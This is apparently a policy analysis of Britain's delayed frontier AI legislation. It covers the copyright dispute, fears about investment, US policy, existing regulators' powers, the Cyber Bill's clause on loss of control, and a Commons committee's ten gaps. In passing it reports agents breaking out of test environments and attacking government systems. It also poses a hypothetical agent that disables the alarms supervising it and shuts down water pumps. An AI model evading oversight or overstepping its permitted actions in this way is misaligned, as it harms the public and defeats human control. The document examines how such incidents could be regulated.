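The copyright dispute is the best documented cause, because ministers acknowledged it in Parliament. Kyle told the Commons in May 2025 that AI and copyright belonged in a separate, comprehensive bill. In November a minister told peers it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until talks with the creative industries and parliamentarians had finished.

Those talks were bound to be slow. The overwhelming majority of respondents to the government's consultation wanted AI companies to pay for training data, and very few supported a new copyright exception of the kind ministers had proposed, as the chair of a Lords committee reminded Kendall in evidence published by UK Parliament. Any bill that included copyright would have alienated either the artists or the AI companies.

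Copyright therefore explains quite well why no bill appeared between June 2025 and March 2026, but not the earlier delay, when the planned bill did not cover copyright. Nor does it explain why ministers did not return to the short bill after March 2026, when they abandoned their preferred option on copyright and promised further work. They had chosen to combine the two subjects, and if they still wanted a frontier law, this was an obvious time to separate them again.

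### Fear of losing investment

The unnamed source in February 2025 said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies, and The Guardian gave the same reason in June. Together, these reports are weaker evidence than they seem because Computing, Jackson and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) all relied on one Guardian article from February 2025, and City AM's three Labour sources probably come from it too.

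Plenty of public evidence shows that ministers worried about regulation and growth in general. In November 2025 a peer told the Lords that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI companies, and that compliance could cost up to €500,000 a year for a high-risk system. The minister called this "an extremely good point". In the notes to the 2026 King's Speech, officials warned that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad.

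Neither figure helps much in judging a frontier law. The compliance cost is for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the peer complained that it falls hardest on small firms. A bill aimed at a handful of giant developers would have applied to almost no start-ups. The notes also attribute the possible departures to "regulatory complexity and capital constraints" together, so it is impossible to tell how many founders would stay if the rules were simpler but the funding was still in California.

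Still, people in the governing party thought the concern was real. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords in June 2026 that the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain "fears impeding growth". She was criticising her own government, which makes her more credible than an opponent would be.

But this fear was not new in February 2025. Ministers had been courting AI companies since the election, and had still repeated the promise of frontier legislation in January. Concern about investment can explain why they were happy to leave the bill alone for so long, but something else probably changed in the six weeks after the Action Plan came out.

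### Washington

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. In February, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which dozens of other countries endorsed. The same month, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and put off the bill.

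The timing fits very well, but the evidence for a causal link is thin. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, said publicly that her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk, which is a pointed question but not evidence that it was. Lord Holmes said that the government was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", but he was an opposition peer with a rival bill to promote. The British government said at the time that the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security.

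The Washington explanation could also mean either that ministers gave in to American pressure or that they feared losing investment. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had chosen to wait and align with the Trump administration because they were worried about Britain's attractiveness to AI companies. On that account, their main concern was still investment. Once Washington had dropped its own rules, any British rule would look worse by comparison, even if no American official ever mentioned it. Peter Mandelson, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, was drafting proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

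None of these reports describes American officials asking Britain to drop the frontier bill. Diplomatic pressure would have meant threatening to withhold something Britain wanted, such as a trade deal, unless it did so. American officials had the means to do this, as they later showed by suspending the Tech Prosperity Deal.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A government competing for investment would be willing to legislate once AI companies stopped objecting. It would also worry less about a rule that applied to every developer selling in Britain, because a developer could not escape it by moving its offices. A government under diplomatic pressure would hold back even from a rule that developers accepted, and would feel freer to act if the White House changed its mind.

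### What happened when Washington changed its mind?

The White House at least partly changed its mind on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Trump had pulled back from signing a similar draft on 21 May because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another law firm, Lewis Brisbois, wrote in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) that the order was a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought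 might slow AI down.

British ministers did not change course when Washington softened, which suggests they had not only been waiting for it to do so. Peers raised the American policy two days later, in the debate of 4 June, and one asked whether Britain would adopt it and make it compulsory. The minister talked about AISI's work and repeated the case for regulating AI at the point of use. Her position was the same in July, and Narayan was still resisting a bill in the autumn.

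Britain did not pass a law after Washington changed direction, which counts against the simplest version of the diplomatic explanation but does not rule out a subtler one. The American order is voluntary, and Britain already had voluntary testing through AISI, so a government that wanted to stay in step with Washington could do so by changing nothing. A compulsory regime would still have gone further than the American order. As late as September 2026, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory pre-release measures, according to Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026).

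Ministers were generally willing to upset American technology companies. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of banning social media for under-16s and of standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Musk. Britain's competition regulator had also just imposed conditions on Google's search business, and one peer pointed out in June that Google had changed its practices without leaving the country. These are all market rules, so a government concerned about investment could adopt them with less risk. They also deal with harms voters could already see. The manifesto promise was about dangers that had mostly not happened yet, which may be why ministers found it easy to put off.

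The British government's tone finally changed in late November, when Burnham told MPs that he wanted to draw "a line in the sand". He proposed four principles: human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on their safety work, and AI for good. In Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he calls for "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

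Burnham may have borrowed the word to make the idea easier to accept in Washington, but the reasons he gave for speaking out were mostly domestic. He had received AISI's warning the day before. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham had also spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.

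That last point counts against the investment explanation, because if developers were asking for guardrails, ministers had less reason to fear that a law would drive them away. Yet the government still would not commit to one, as Khan noted the following day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). The developers may have wanted common rules everywhere, and might have objected to a separate British regime. An international agreement would also suit a government worried about investment, because no country would lose business by going first.

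Waiting for a G20 agreement before legislating would give Washington a large say over Britain's timetable. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block or weaken any compact that Burnham proposes in Manchester. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, and Barker observed in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) that his timeline could shift dramatically. But if ministers do wait, Britain will not have a frontier law until at least three years after Labour promised one.

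## What can Britain require of frontier developers today?

Britain has no statute on frontier models, but frontier developers that sell there must obey the same laws as other companies. The laws on personal data, illegal content and competition carry very large fines. None of these laws lets officials insist on testing a dangerous model before it goes on sale. A clause that ministers added to the Cyber Bill in October 2026 would let the state investigate some accidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

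### Laws that already apply to developers

Data protection law has the widest reach. It covers foreign companies, such as OpenAI, that offer services to people in Britain. A developer needs a lawful reason to use personal data and must assess the risks in advance if its plans could seriously affect people's rights. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can demand information, inspect a company and order it to stop using the data. It can also fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

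In 2023 the ICO used these powers against Snap, which had added a chatbot called My AI to its Snapchat app. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, but the ICO pursued Snap, which had made the chatbot available to children.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks and search engines to protect users from illegal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Whether the Act covers a chatbot has depended on how people use it. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, after people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images and shared them there. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the separate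 Grok app. The next month ministers promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The extended duties would cover what a chatbot produces for its users, but not the underlying model's capabilities, such as its ability to hack into banks.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules of conduct for a technology company with entrenched power in a British market. It brought Google's search business under that regime in October 2025, including the AI summaries above the search results but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA also enforces consumer law, so it could fine a developer for misleading the public about how safe a product was. But these powers would do little to constrain a small company that built a dangerous model and advertised it honestly.

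Sector regulators mostly oversee particular uses of AI. If a developer markets a model for diagnosing patients, the model counts as a medical device and must meet safety standards before the developer can sell it. Those standards generally don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even if a doctor asks it for a diagnosis.

Finance comes closest to regulating the supplier directly. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and other financial regulators can then demand information from the company and make it test its systems. A frontier developer could qualify if enough banks came to depend on its model. The tests would check whether the service keeps running, though, because the regime exists to keep banks open.

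On 16 November 2026 the heads of the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority wrote to ministers about personal AI agents due to launch in Britain. They said existing law already applied and companies had to meet their obligations before launching, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. This is about as close as British law comes to a pre-release check on a frontier developer. It applies only because the developer is selling to the public, and the regulators' main concerns are presumably privacy and fair treatment.

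The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, also complains that developers can pass legal liability to the companies that deploy their systems. Those companies are often smaller and less able to spot the risks.

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into banking software. If the developer respects people's privacy, blocks illegal content and competes fairly, no British regulator can make it test the model's hacking ability, show AISI the results or delay the release. If the model escapes from a test environment in California, the developer does not have to tell anyone in Britain.

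Ministers can only make requests of frontier developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan tells them, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." On the same day, 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had spent weeks working with developers and the American government to keep AISI's pre-release access, including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland. AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right of access would have strengthened Britain's case, but a developer might still have followed a conflicting request from the White House.

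### How an AI clause got into the Cyber Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025 as an update to rules from 2018 rather than as an AI law. Those rules require companies running essential services, such as water and electricity, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) also cover changes to regulators' powers to demand information and impose fines.

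The Bill covers companies that provide relevant services in Britain wherever they are established, much like a market rule, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It also adds large data centres to the list of essential services, which is closer to a location rule. If Stargate UK goes ahead, its operator will probably have to secure the site and report incidents there, regardless of what the models it houses can do.

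It was less clear whether the Bill covered the models themselves. A company that sells access to a model over the internet is a little like a cloud-computing provider, which the 2018 rules already cover. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services on the list. They wanted to find out whether the definition already included language models and agents.

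TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a proposal in February by Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, to make companies include in their incident reports any new kind of failure involving machine learning, even if someone had prevented the damage. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a "kill switch" that would let ministers shut down data centres if an AI system threatened lives, essential services or national security, Computer Weekly reported. It would not stop a model that serves British customers from a data centre abroad, such as one in Virginia.

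On 23 September 2026 Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, only that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". Narayan's statement of 12 October was more specific. Much of it was about the government's own defences. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 software weaknesses across 18 departments, and ministers were urgently extending the work. But he also said ministers were considering how the Cyber Bill could protect essential services from loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses.

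Ministers tabled the AI clause a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Ministers had gone from considering the idea to winning the Lords' agreement in two weeks, but in more than two years they had not even opened a consultation on the frontier law they had promised.

### What would the clause allow?

The trigger is a compromise (a breach of a computer system) that may stem from loss of control of an AI agent. The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Investigators would not have to prove that an agent had escaped control before asking what happened, and a reasonable suspicion might be enough.

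This trigger would seem not to apply if a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and it obeys, because nobody has lost control of the agent. The Bill's ordinary reporting rules would apply, but they require the hospital to report. Burnham told MPs in November that reports of "AI-assisted" attacks were rising sharply, and the term suggests that people were behind them. The trigger also doesn't depend on whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

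The clause's reach is less certain. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Under the Bill, regulators can designate a company as a critical supplier if its failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith wrote that an AI developer could come under the Bill this way if an energy company or data centre used its model.

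As introduced, however, the Bill allowed regulators to designate only companies that supply the operator directly. OpenAI could qualify if it sold a model to an electricity network. Smith thought the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could qualify too. That seems doubtful if the network downloaded the model without ever dealing with the developer.

On Smith's reading, officials could largely decide when to inspect an AI company, examine its systems or order it to test a model, and ministers could penalise a company that refused. When ministers introduced the Bill, its highest ordinary penalty was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the same ceiling applied to Google's parent company, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum fine would be around $16 billion.

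Secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow the clause, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and most of the detail will come then. Parliament can approve or reject such regulations but can rarely amend them, so ministers will have much freedom to decide which developers must do what. Ministers have also proposed sharing information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. This limit may reassure developers if they have to report their models' weaknesses.

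According to the government's factsheet, the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI. Smith and the government could both be right, because the clause gives officials strong powers over companies in many countries, but only for a particular kind of accident. A cautious minister might use it to send in investigators after an AI agent had damaged a power station. A more ambitious one might try to write regulations requiring developers to test for loss of control before supplying any power station, though it is unclear how far the clause would support that.

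Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. Ministers tabled the clause a week before the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, and MPs had already finished their line-by-line work on the Bill. After the Lords agreed to the clause, the Bill still needed a third reading there. Because it had begun in the Commons, MPs then had to approve the Lords' changes, which they usually debate only briefly. Even after the Bill becomes an Act, the clause will require very little of developers until ministers have consulted industry and written the regulations.

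### An agent disrupts a water company

Suppose an English water company hires a British software firm to manage its pumps with an AI agent. The firm builds the agent on an American developer's model. One night the agent, which has instructions to save electricity, disables some alarms that keep interrupting its work and then shuts down several pumps. By morning 300,000 people have no water.

Under the 2018 rules, the water company has most of the obligations. It must restore the supply, compensate customers if the interruption lasts long enough and report the incident to the authorities within 72 hours. The authorities can ask whether it took sensible precautions before giving an agent control of its pumps, and fine it up to £17 million if it did not.

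The software firm owes the water company whatever it promised in their contract. The American developer owes the software firm whatever it promised in theirs, and developers' standard terms usually limit their liability to a small amount. The water company could try suing the developer for negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses when the two companies have no contract with each other.

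The developer does not have to report the incident to the British government or hand over its records. AISI could ask to examine the model, and the developer would probably agree, because refusing would look bad.

The Cyber Bill would change some of this. The water company would have to send an initial report within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The software firm might also have to report if it was large enough and its work counted as a managed IT service. The AI clause would probably apply, since the agent had disabled the alarms that let people supervise it. Once the regulations existed, officials might be able to inspect the developer, require tests to find out why the agent did this, and penalise the developer if it refused.

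If the incident threatened national security, ministers could also order the water company to disconnect the agent. Spencer explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026) that clause 43 lets ministers give directions to regulated companies, including directions to remove or modify goods and services. This would work even if the American developer ignored the British government, because the order would go to a company in Britain. However, unregulated businesses could keep using the same model.

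Investigators would have a harder time if the software firm had downloaded an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The developer might have no British office and no records of what the agent did, because the agent ran on somebody else's computers. Whichever model the firm had used, none of these powers would have required the developer to give officials evidence of the model's safety before releasing it.

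### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that problem in October 2026. At its first hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee also promised to assess the protections proposed for the Cyber Bill against what it heard.

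The ten gaps that the committee set out in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November include the lack of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee listed these two even though the Lords had agreed three weeks earlier to the Cyber Bill's AI clause, which would help with both when an agent damages an essential service.

Market rules could fill most of the ten gaps:

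| Gap identified by the committee | Kind of rule that could fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms and risks that society will accept | Either, since other rules would depend on the definition |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Market rule |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Market rule |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | Location rule |
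| No evidence of safety before release | Market rule |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Market rule for incidents in Britain; location rule for those inside a laboratory |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Market rule |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible releases | Market rule on paper, but hard to enforce against foreign developers |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Market rule |
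| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Location rule |

Internal use is the hardest of these. A developer may use a new model for months to write code and do research before selling it. If it does this in San Francisco, a market rule would have no British sale to apply to. A location rule would cover Google DeepMind's work in London, so it would fall most heavily on the company that does most to make Britain an AI maker. Parliament could avoid this by making good internal controls a condition of later selling the model in Britain, but officials in London would struggle to check whether a company in California had followed them.

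Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Parliament could ban British companies from offering a dangerous open-weight model, but it could not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing one or easily stop people in Britain from downloading it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expected the low cost of such models to speed up their adoption around the world.

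Whistleblower protection has a similar problem. British employment law can protect an engineer at Google DeepMind in London who contacts AISI, but an engineer in California would have to rely mainly on American law.

The ICO and Ofcom already regulate foreign companies because they serve people in Britain, and Parliament could use the same basis to require testing before a model goes on sale here. The committee was therefore too pessimistic about market rules when it wrote that companies outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach" develop most of the leading models. Britain has much less power over what those companies do in their laboratories abroad.

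### What did the committee want instead?

The committee thought five approaches might be needed together. Parliament would pass targeted laws against known risks and make it a crime to misuse models to cause harm. Developers would have a statutory duty to prevent harm, and the public would have digital rights and remedies. Britain would also work towards an international convention on AI safety. The committee asked ministers for a strategy explaining how these measures would fit with existing law.

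For a frontier developer, the duty to prevent harm could be the biggest change. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974. They have to keep people safe as far as is reasonably practicable, and the main statute does not list every precaution. This approach could suit AI well, because Parliament would not need to pass a new law each time a model gained a dangerous ability. But the duty would also be vague, because a developer could not know whether it had done enough until someone decided how much risk was acceptable, which is the first gap on the committee's list.

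Someone would also have to enforce the duty. AISI has the experts, but developers might speak less freely to testers who could fine them. A separate regulator would keep testing apart from enforcement, but it would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists or rely on AISI's findings. If it used those findings, developers might become just as guarded with AISI.

The committee presented all this as good for the economy. It cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It argued that Britain would get the full benefit only if people trusted AI, and that recent incidents, including cases of agents breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems, had damaged that trust. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and water companies, which have a lot to lose from an unreliable agent, but weaker for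 the general public, many of whom use chatbots every day despite such incidents.

The government normally has two months to reply to a Commons committee, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Burnham gave an early indication of it when he set out his four principles on 30 November, and Byrne told him they echoed the report. Burnham wanted developers to report incidents rapidly, which would fill one of the gaps if he made it compulsory. He also said people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but not whether he meant the developer or the state. A power for the state to halt a deployment would go much further than anything in the Cyber Bill's AI clause.

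Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside developers' laboratories to check how well the companies manage risks. Parliament could require this of Google DeepMind in London. To get experts into OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, it would have to make access a condition of selling in Britain or persuade OpenAI to let them in.

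## Is it contradictory to court frontier developers and postpone rules for them?

Courting frontier developers and postponing rules for them go together quite naturally, because a government that wants a company's goodwill has an obvious reason not to regulate it yet. The critics object that ministers promised both to attract these companies and to bind them, and have so far only done the attracting. Their complaint combines four charges that need different evidence:

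- Attracting developers and binding them are incompatible aims.
- The aims are compatible on paper, but each makes the other harder in practice.
- The state has a conflict of interest, because it hosts, funds, buys from and tests the same companies.
- A government that promises rules for later loses the will to make them as its stake in the industry grows.

### Are the aims incompatible?

Two aims are incompatible only if no country could achieve both. Britain hosts some of the world's largest banks and regulates them closely. It could also host Google DeepMind in London and legally require the company to give AISI access to its models, as the company has already agreed to do voluntarily.

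Most of the critics themselves reject this charge. Lord Holmes, opening the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, called the supposed choice between regulation and innovation "a falsehood that recurs with tedious inevitability" (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, accepted that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off".

This was awkward for her to accept, because if good rules don't reduce growth, ministers can't use growth as a reason to delay them. Peter Kyle had put himself in a similar position on 29 January 2025, when he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that Britain could now harness AI's potential by "building on steps we are taking to ensure AI safety" (Kyle, 2025). On that account, safety comes first and growth depends on it, yet within a month the government had postponed the safety bill.

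### Do rules repel developers or attract them?

Some peers thought rules would put Britain at a disadvantage. Lord Young, a Conservative, said more regulation was the last thing one of Britain's few growing industries needed. He ranked Britain third in the world in AI and asked how long it would stay there under heavy-handed rules. Lord Markham, another Conservative, compared over-regulated countries to the Aztecs, whose large army lost to a small Spanish one with better technology.

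Neither argument is very effective against the law Labour had promised. Lord Young worried that a regulator for the whole economy would hurt "scrappy upstarts", which Labour's bill would have spared. The Aztecs in Lord Markham's comparison lacked the technology, but a duty to let AISI test a model would not in itself stop Britain from building or buying one.

Others hold that clear rules help attract developers. Steven Farmer, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury, told City AM in February 2025 that "businesses want certainty" and that the EU had provided it. He said many businesses agreed that the EU had struck a good balance, but he offered no figures. Lord Holmes cited telecoms regulation, which he called a "key enabler" of the British industry.

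Baroness Harding, also a Conservative, wanted a commission like the committee Mary Warnock chaired on human embryology in the 1980s. That committee is probably the best example, because its work led to a 1990 law and a specialist regulator, and British scientists have since done research under licence that some other countries forbid.

The telephone and fertility examples show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but not that a company would choose London over San Francisco because London had a frontier law. A telephone company that wants British customers has to put cables under British streets, and a fertility clinic needs its patients to visit, whereas a frontier developer can serve Britain from Virginia. Neither Farmer nor the peers named a developer that had chosen a location because it had a frontier law.

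The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means testing and checking AI systems for others. This would create work for testers rather than developers. Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. It found that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. The first figure suggests that a law would be popular, but neither is much help in predicting where OpenAI would open its next office.

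The need for certainty is a better argument against postponing rules than for it. Developers can plan more easily for a law they have read, or for no law at all, than for one that ministers keep postponing without ruling out. If certainty attracts investment, Britain would do better either to legislate or to say that it won't.

Courting frontier developers probably conflicts a little with regulating them, because any duty burdens the companies and ministers want them to like Britain. A rule covering research done in Britain would create more conflict than one covering models offered there, because it would give Google DeepMind a reason to move people out of London.

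### The case for waiting

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the strongest defence of the government's position on 8 July 2026, when Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force a company to hand over a model. According to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-release access because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access through "capability, not statute". He asked why anyone would switch from a mechanism that was working.

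This argument is serious because a legal right to examine a model is of little use to a government with no staff who can test it, and developers have a reason to cooperate with experts who find flaws they missed. But the argument assumes that the access will last, and Narayan himself called that access "very tenuous".

Two months later Anthropic did not offer AISI its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) wrote that AISI's access had always depended on the "good grace" of American companies and that officials now suspected it depended on the American government too. Dacombe is not campaigning for a tougher law, since he or she opposes bans and wants Britain to use its soft power.

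Narayan's argument also gives little support to courting developers. He credited the skills AISI had built up and stressed that developers cooperated even though they were not based in Britain. If he is right, a government that wants influence should spend money on good testers, because it gains little by offering companies data-centre sites and public contracts. Anthropic had a significant London office and an agreement with the British government, but AISI still did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

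Another defence is that regulating AI by sector is a deliberate choice and leaves no gap. Lord Markham doubted that one regulator could cover health, defence and the media. Baroness Lloyd told peers that ministers had written to 19 regulators in January 2026 asking how each would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Holmes asked her what happens in a field with no competent regulator.

Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said that the serious risks of models such as Claude Mythos "originate at the point of development", before there is any use of the model for a sector regulator to examine. After OpenAI agents attacked government systems, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the companies developing and deploying such agents were "the only actors that could have changed the outcome" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

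Early rules might also age badly. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, did not want Parliament to be still discussing an AI law in seven years' time, as he said had happened with the Online Safety Act. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in December 2026 that legal regulation would be too slow and called for a "moral framework" instead, according to Methven (2026), in *Who’ll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*

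This is a good objection to a law that lists dangerous capabilities, because the list would soon be out of date, but it is much weaker against a law that lets AISI examine whatever developers build next. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had proposed a bill to make AISI a statutory body that would test models and advise ministers, who could then update the rules without a new act. He also pointed out that a future government could shut AISI down "overnight", which gives anyone who values its capability as much as Narayan does a reason to protect it by statute.

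### Is there anyone to regulate?

Ministers often add that Britain has hardly any frontier developers. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on 6 December 2026 that pausing AI was not possible, partly because "it's the US that has the frontier firms". Narayan told MPs in July that none of the main developers was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view".

Narayan overstated this, since DeepMind Technologies is a British company. Britain could not do much about a training run in Texas, but it could apply a market rule to developers based abroad. Ministers evidently accept this when the danger is an AI agent damaging a power station, because their AI clause in the Cyber Bill could apply to foreign developers.

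The argument also stops applying if the maker policy succeeds, because Britain would then have frontier developers to regulate, some of them partly funded by the state. It would surely be easier to agree on their duties beforehand, while no British company has anything to lose.

### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

By September 2026 some politicians wanted much more than the manifesto had promised. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

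Later that month, Narayan claimed that Britain's lack of infrastructure and its copyright law already amounted to a ban. He said it was "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots.

John Buyers of CMS objected that training AI on licensed material is lawful. Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, told Breese that he knew of no leading case on training AI on copyrighted material. He added that superintelligence is "not a defined legal concept", which makes it hard to say that any law bans it. Apart from sector rules and general emergency powers, Buyers found "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" in British law.

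Copyright is a poor substitute for a safety law because it doesn't take into account how dangerous a model is. It could stop a company from training a harmless poetry model on unlicensed novels, but it would allow another to train a model for designing toxins on licensed chemistry journals.

The government's conduct also suggests that frontier training is legal. Cosine is training Lumen Sovereign entirely in Britain, on the public supercomputer in Bristol, according to the law firm DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*. If Narayan were right about the law, his government would be lending a company a supercomputer for an illegal purpose. He could reply that Lumen is not really a frontier model, but that would embarrass a government that wants Britain to be an AI maker.

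Narayan's point about infrastructure is true for now but will weaken as Britain adds data centres. He put the country's data-centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he wanted more by 2030, to give it "a minimal level of sovereign capability". Breese found that officials had already estimated capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and that forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, so it is impossible to say when the shortage would stop protecting Britain.

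The same goes for copyright. Times Higher Education's *The UK’s copyright laws will hobble its AI ambitions* argues that companies such as Stability AI process their data in the United States because of British law. *Permission to learn*, from the centre-right think tank Onward, calls the rules a threat to Britain's hopes of becoming an "AI superpower". Narayan presented these rules as a safeguard, but both publications treat them as the main thing to get rid of.

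Narayan therefore can't bring frontier developers to Britain and also go without rules for them. Britain will not make frontier language models while the barriers remain. If the government removes them, the ban will end too, and Britain will need the law he declined to write.

He could avoid the contradiction by aiming lower. In July he told MPs that the government was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. It preferred areas where Britain was already strong, such as computer vision, drug discovery and new materials. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* goes further, saying Britain "cannot and should not" compete to train frontier models. This policy is coherent and may well be right for a country with about 3% of the world's computing power. But it gives up much of what Clifford meant by a maker, and Britain would still need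 rules, because a system that is very good at designing medicines might also be good at designing poisons.

### Can the state be host, investor, customer and tester?

Someone who has to judge a company has a conflict of interest if they would gain by judging it kindly, even if they have done nothing wrong. The British state wants Google DeepMind to grow in London, uses frontier models in public services, and has backed DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs. But AISI, a government body, might have to tell ministers that a Google model is unsafe.

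The investments matter least at present, because they are small and mostly go to companies that don't build frontier models. The other roles create a more obvious conflict. Narayan told MPs that one of his first acts as a minister was negotiating to bring 100,000 AI chips to Britain. In the same hearing, he had to answer for the testing of the companies whose models run on such chips.

The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power, with the Atomic Energy Commission both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. Britain moved AISI out of the science department in July 2026, but Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, so one minister is still involved in both jobs.

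Critics cited Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan, as an example. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it involving AI. Two days later Onwurah wrote to Narayan, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that this arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest".

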